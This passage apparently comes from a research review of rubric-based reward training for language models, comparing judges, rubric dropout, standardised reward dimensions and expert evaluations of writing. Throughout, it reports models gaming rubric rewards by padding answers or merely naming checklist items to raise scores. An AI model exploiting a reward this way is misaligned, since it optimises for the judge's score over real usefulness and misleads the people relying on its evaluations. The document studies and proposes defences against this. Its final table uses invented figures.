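How far appropriateness fell depends on which model judges it. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On an earlier set of answers labeled by physicians, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (an F1-based score of 0.62, against 0.65), but it did worse on criteria about the complexity of responses (0.45 against 0.57). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. With GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and the word-for-word groups scored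 slightly higher than the rewritten ones (22.4 against 20.3).

The judges disagreed even more when they compared whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided consistently, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, DeepSeek chose it in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Without experts, we can't tell whether training made the science answers much better or much worse. On a general set of criteria for appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them in writing.

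### Changing which criteria count at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left the criteria as they were but stopped rewarding all of them all the time. At each training step, their program drops a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

R = Σ(m × w × s) / Σ(m × w)

Here m is 1 if a criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't, and w and s are its weight and verdict as before. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them is still fair.

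Dropout makes the incentive to exploit an easy criterion less reliable but doesn't remove it, because each criterion keeps its relative importance on average. Suppose two answers tie on nine of ten equal criteria, and one leads on the tenth because it includes a stock summary. If the program drops five criteria at random, that lead disappears half the time. An answer that leads on six criteria and ties on the other four always keeps its lead, because at least one of the six remains. Yang and colleagues offer a more general version of this argument as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

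Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on separate prompts from a difficult part of HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
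|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it helped mainly after the peak. A developer would have done better to stop at the best checkpoint, as identified by the stronger judge, than to train longer with dropout. The ordinary reward's best science score was 67.5, ten points above dropout's late average. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a late medical score of 27.7, below the result with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

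Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all these results come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Only one setting, a 4B model in medicine, has repeat runs. Ordinary dropout gave a late score of 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, while block dropout gave 25.1 and 25.9, so the method with the higher score changed between runs. The two-point gain from dropout in medicine is smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two ordinary dropout runs. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

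### Balancing the parts of a rubric

A rising total score can also hide a decline in one part of the rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided the criteria for chat into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained Qwen3-4B, the total rose, but the score for communication style stalled and the score on conciseness criteria fell steadily. The dimensions that improved had much more weight than those that stalled or declined.

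Their remedy is to compare the answers to a prompt on each dimension separately. For each dimension, they subtract the average score from each answer's score and divide by the standard deviation:

standardised score = (score − average) / standard deviation

They then average the standardised scores with equal weights. Suppose content has 90% of the weight and style 10%, and the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 on content and 0.20 on style. In the weighted sum, content contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the differences between answers, and style contributes 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. With equal weights alone, style would contribute 0.10 and content 0.025, so style would dominate. Standardising first gives both the same influence. Consistent with this, Xia and colleagues found that equal weights alone lowered the late score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 64.8.

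The table shows average scores over steps 400 to 600. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, so its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
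| Weighted sum, about 50% of criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Standardised dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Standardising helped most in chat and science, where the weights were most uneven, and did no better than dropout in medicine. The largest gain, 9 points on GPQA Diamond, is uncertain. The benchmark has only 198 questions, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two training methods on it ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three runs.

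The model trained with the ordinary weighted sum still ended well above the untrained model on all four benchmarks, so a rubric reward doesn't always do more harm than good. Its ResearchQA score late in training was only 0.4 points below its peak, so a steep decline isn't inevitable with this reward. Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family on science rubrics from the same collection, and its ResearchQA score fell 21.6 points from its peak. The two studies used different training judges (GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o-mini) and differed in their evaluation and other settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

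Xia and colleagues also tried to capture what a rubric leaves out. They took scores from a reward model trained on overall preferences, removed the part that the rubric's dimensions could predict, and added the remainder as another dimension. This raised the late Arena-Hard score to 79.6. The preference model alone reached 77.1, compared with 72.5 for the balanced rubric, so in chat a general preference signal helped more than any of the repairs to the rubric. However, Arena-Hard uses a language model to choose between whole answers, which may favor a model trained on overall preferences.

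## Testing whether models trained on rubrics write better

Most of the declines under rubric rewards were in medical advice, where a longer answer can make it harder to find what the patient most needs to know. The results may differ for essays, stories and reports. Testing this requires comparing texts the models wrote before and after training, and the result depends heavily on who compares them.

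A higher score from the judge used in training is the weakest evidence that a model writes better, because training optimizes for that score. A different model with a rubric can avoid some of the training judge's errors but will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. A model without a rubric could detect what the rubric omits, though it may share the training judge's preferences. The best evidence comes from experts who have never seen the rubric, don't know which model wrote each text, and judge each text as a whole.

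### Gains according to other models

Liu and colleagues trained two small models for *R2-Write*, using the rubrics that experts had checked by endorsement. The models first imitated 3,000 examples of a writer drafting a text, finding faults in it and revising it. They were then trained on 5,000 more requests, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. The judge rewarded texts that matched or beat a reference text, and revisions in the model's reasoning that fixed a real fault. WritingBench's critic scored the results out of 100.

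| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Imitating a larger model's answers | not reported | 78.8 |
| Rubric reward alone | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| Imitating examples with revisions | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Imitating examples with revisions, then both rewards | 80.2 | 83.8 |

Most of the gain came from imitation. The rewards then added 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger. For Qwen3-8B, copying a larger model's answers worked about as well as the rubric reward alone. With the same training algorithm, Qwen3-8B reached only 73.4 when the judge rated each text separately instead of comparing it with a reference.

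The experts' 90.3% endorsement rate can't confirm these gains, because they reviewed scores for texts written by a model without this training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which provided none of the training rewards, scored the models on WritingBench and on a second benchmark of creative-writing prompts. The results for trained models are averages over three runs.

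| Training | WritingBench, 4B model | Creative writing, 4B model | WritingBench, 8B model | Creative writing, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 27.9 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning on selected examples | 63.9 | 35.5 | 68.2 | 43.8 |
| Rubric reward, weighted sum | 64.6 | 35.0 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| Rubric reward, rewritten groups | 67.1 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 43.1 |

Training with the weighted sum raised the 4B model's WritingBench score by 15.4 points, and plain fine-tuning raised it by 14.7. Scores from the three weighted-sum runs ranged from 63.6 to 66.3, so the two methods are practically tied. On creative writing, the 8B model gained nearly 8 points from fine-tuning and only about 3 from the weighted sum. The fine-tuning also used rubrics, because its examples were chosen by their rubric scores.

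The rewritten groups did best on WritingBench at both sizes. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote those groups and scored the texts, which may have raised their scores.

### Judges without a rubric

The researchers also had two judges compare texts by the untrained 4B model with texts by the model trained on the weighted sum, without giving the judges a rubric. Each judge compared 300 pairs in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's text in 292 pairs and the untrained model's in none. GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model's text in 266 pairs and the untrained model's in four. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order. Averaged over the three training runs, the untrained model won 0.0% of the pairs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided and 1.4% of those that GPT-5.6-luna decided. In medicine, both judges had preferred the untrained model.

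Scores on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, show the same pattern, rising by 16.0 points from 38.9 in writing and falling by 28.9 points from 50.0 in medicine. These methods therefore found a reversal in medicine but not in writing.

The number of criteria can't explain the difference, since the medical and writing rubrics both had roughly 30 positive criteria per prompt. The difference may arise partly because a model gains less by just mentioning a checklist item in writing, where a story can't show suspense by mentioning it. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but only 1.3 in writing, too little to distinguish from zero.

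In writing, however, padding a text with unrequested material still raised the reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine (22.7). It also cut the share of texts that passed the repetition criterion by 37.5 points, the largest drop in the four fields tested. Despite this incentive to pad, the trained model's scores on the general criteria rose.

The researchers suggest that writing models may work extra material into a text instead of adding it at the end. Their follow-up gives this idea little support. In medicine and science, extra material earned about the same reward whether it was worked in or added at the end. In writing, the placement seemed to matter a little more, but the versions with the material worked in were also longer, which could explain the difference.

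Two simpler explanations are possible. Someone who asks for a detailed proposal usually wants more material than a parent who asks about a baby's fever. The small model may also have written so poorly at first that almost any sensible training would have helped, which would fit the fine-tuning results.

All of this depends on the judges recognising better writing. They were instructed to consider whether a text was useful, relevant, suited to the person asking and free of unnecessary length. Those are sensible criteria for judging an answer, but they hardly cover voice, rhythm or imagery. No people read the texts, and writing had no equivalent of the physicians' criteria that revealed the problem in medicine.

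A nearly unanimous verdict also doesn't show how much better the trained texts are. Suppose training makes every text more complete and more ornate, and the judge favors both changes. The judge will choose the trained model's text every time, even if editors would choose it only 55% of the time, or 40%. This is realistic, because GPT-4o and o3 both preferred the professionally edited version of a paragraph less than half the time.

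### Experts who scored with the benchmark's criteria

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, had people read the trained models' writing. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a rubric for each of 19,000 requests. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities of a good response, merged them into 5 to 8 criteria, and described what each score on a criterion means. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate the best of five answers that Qwen3-32B had written to each of 15,000 requests. For the other 4,000 or so, they trained on rewards that Qwen3-32B gave using the rubrics. The reward was a text's total score divided by the highest possible total, so criteria with longer scales counted for more.

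Four experts scored anonymous texts from before and after training, using WritingBench's criteria, scale and formula. The table compares their scores with those of four automated judges. The critic scored the texts under a different procedure, so only its gains can be compared with those in the other rows.

| Who scored the texts | 4B model before and after | Gain | 8B model before and after | Gain |
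|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench's critic | 0.681, 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713, 0.871 | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523, 0.721 | 0.198 | 0.573, 0.747 | 0.174 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.521, 0.720 | 0.199 | 0.568, 0.745 | 0.177 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479, 0.598 | 0.119 | 0.524, 0.651 | 0.127 |
| Four experts | 0.546, 0.708 | 0.162 | 0.592, 0.741 | 0.149 |

The experts saw gains about as large as the automated judges did. If the models had mainly learned to get credit for criteria that their texts didn't meet, the experts should have seen much smaller gains. The similar gains are good evidence that the trained models' texts meet the benchmark's criteria better.

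It is much weaker evidence that the texts are better overall, because the experts had to score by those criteria. An expert who scored the two retirement speeches for Maureen by their stated requirements would have to rank the duller one higher. Zhao and colleagues report only the average of the four experts' scores, without measuring how much the experts agreed. They also don't describe the experts' professional backgrounds or state how many texts the experts read. Five models' answers to all 1,000 requests would come to 5,000 texts, so the experts presumably read a sample.

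It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rubric reward. The critic's score for the 4B model rose from 0.681 to 0.816 after the imitation stage, and the reward added the last 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain. Experts scored only the untrained and fully trained versions, so their scores don't separate the effects of the two stages.

The trained models also had the advantage of receiving a rubric with each request, written by RubricGen-4B, a small model trained to write rubrics. The untrained models saw only the request. A rubric can raise scores without any training of the writer. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score from the critic rose from 0.796 to 0.864 when it revised its drafts using RubricGen-4B's criteria. The study's comparison of training methods doesn't include the untrained Qwen3-4B with the same rubrics, so it doesn't show how much the training itself contributed.

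The automated judges disagreed most about literature and art. On those requests, the 4B model gained 0.20 according to the critic but only 0.09 according to GLM-5.1. The critic also scored it above LongWriter-Zero-32B, a larger model trained for writing, by 0.84 to 0.79, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both scored it lower. The experts' published scores aren't broken down by field, so we can't tell which judge agreed with them more closely on literary writing.

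Small gains are also hard to compare between studies. With the same critic, LongWriter-Zero-32B scored 80.2 out of 100 in *Writer-R1* and 76.6 in *R2-Write*. That 3.6-point difference is larger than the 2 to 3 points that the rewards added after imitation training in *R2-Write*.

### Experts who ranked whole texts

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts for overall judgments, but they tested a way of choosing texts instead of training the writer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned versions of the two models then produced 20 edits of each draft by finding weak phrases and replacing them. The researchers scored all the edits with their reward model, which was trained on professional writers' edits, and removed any that scored lower than the draft.

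Nine professional writers ranked three versions by overall quality: the draft, the edit with the highest score, and an edit picked at random from those that remained. Three writers ranked each set, for a total of 300 rankings. With three texts, a mean rank converts to the share of comparisons that a text won:

share won = (3 − mean rank) / 2

| Version | Mean rank | Approximate share of comparisons won |
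|---|---|---|
| Edit with the highest score | 1.58 | 71% |
| Random edit | 2.09 | 45% |
| Draft | 2.26 | 37% |

Editing alone helped only a little, even after the researchers removed the low-scoring edits. Choosing the highest-scoring edit helped much more, and ranked first in all three kinds of writing and for both models. The writers judged without set criteria, so this directly tests whether they consider higher-scoring writing better overall.

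The score predicted preferences better when the gap was large. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. This matters for training because many methods, including the one in *Writer-R1*, divide the score differences between answers to the same request by the standard deviation of those scores. If the scores are all similar, a gap of 0.3 can influence the model as much as a gap of 3 would among more varied scores, even though the smaller gap hardly predicts which text an expert would prefer.

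The result may also depend on shared taste, because the reward model learned from writers with much the same training as the nine who ranked the texts. Other editors might agree with it less. The model also uses no rubric, so its success is not evidence for rubric scores.

### Why choosing the best of 20 is a milder test than training

A scorer that works well for choosing among 20 edits may still be a poor reward. Suppose 1% of the edits have a fault that the scorer always rewards. The chosen edit will have the fault whenever at least one of the 20 does:

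1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Experts would still see 82 sound texts in 100 and might well approve of the scorer. If the fault occurred in one in 10,000 edits, it would appear in only 0.2% of the chosen edits, and the experts would probably never see it.

Training can make the same rare fault common. If the fault began in one in 10,000 texts and each step raised its odds by 5%, as in the example of padded answers, it would appear in 99.6% of texts after 300 steps. Training can reward the fault only once the model produces it, but a run like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* generates 153,600 answers (300 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each prompt). The fault would appear in about 15 of them even if it never became more common.

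The edits also stayed close to the draft because the editing model could only replace particular phrases. A model in training can change the structure, length and subject matter of its writing as well.

Researchers can make selection a harder test of the scorer by choosing from larger sets of edits. They could have experts compare the highest-scoring edit out of 20 with the highest-scoring edits out of 200 and 2,000. If the score keeps rising but the experts stop preferring the edits chosen from larger sets, training a model on the score would probably also raise it without improving the writing. This test costs much less than a training run, but it can't reveal faults that appear only after training has changed the model.

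### A test of rubric training with blind experts

A direct test would have experts give overall judgments of the same model's writing from before and after rubric training, without knowing which was which. Zhao and colleagues studied rubric training, but their experts scored by criteria instead of judging the writing overall. Chakrabarty and colleagues did collect overall judgments, but they did not train the writing model on the score.

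Before training, the researchers set aside 200 prompts written by someone who hasn't seen the rubrics, including some for kinds of writing that the training data lack. They save five versions of the model: the untrained one, one trained only to imitate good examples, and three from during the reward training, such as at steps 50, 150 and 300. If the reward training starts from the imitation version, comparing that version with the later ones separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the examples. The researchers include a rubric in the prompt for all five versions or for none.

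For the main comparison, each prompt asks for 300 to 350 words, and a program discards any text outside that range and requests another. This keeps experts from simply preferring the longer or shorter text. But if the trained model usually pads its writing, the program will keep only its unusually short texts, and the experts won't see the padding. They should therefore also compare texts written for another 50 prompts with no length requirement.

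For each prompt, three experts rank the five texts by how much they would like to publish them. The experts work alone, see the texts in random order and don't know the source of any text. Nobody who wrote or checked the rubrics takes part. Experts who read too many texts by one model may start to recognise its habits, so each might rank the texts for only 25 prompts. The main comparison would then need 24 experts.

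With 200 prompts, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a preference if the majority of experts favored one version on 60% of prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts. At the same rate per text, the 600 rankings in the main comparison would cost about $10,000.

Automated judges then evaluate the same texts, both with the rubric and without it. Suppose the rubric score was 0.50 before training and the results are as follows (all the figures are invented):

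| Steps of reward training | Rubric score | Judge without a rubric prefers this version to the untrained one | Experts prefer this version to the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 75% | 58% |
| 150 | 0.71 | 90% | 65% |
| 300 | 0.78 | 97% | 52% |

The experts' preferences suggest that the writing improved until about step 150 and then got worse, while both automated measures suggest that the model kept improving. If the experts had seen only the first and last versions, training would have appeared to make almost no difference. The researchers can check for the decline directly, because each expert ranked the step-150 and step-300 texts for the same prompt.

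After ranking each set, the experts write a sentence about why they preferred their first choice to their last. If many of them complain that the step-300 stories explain their own endings, for instance, the researchers can add a criterion that penalizes this and train again. The next test will need new prompts and new experts, since the first group's opinions will already be part of the rubric.
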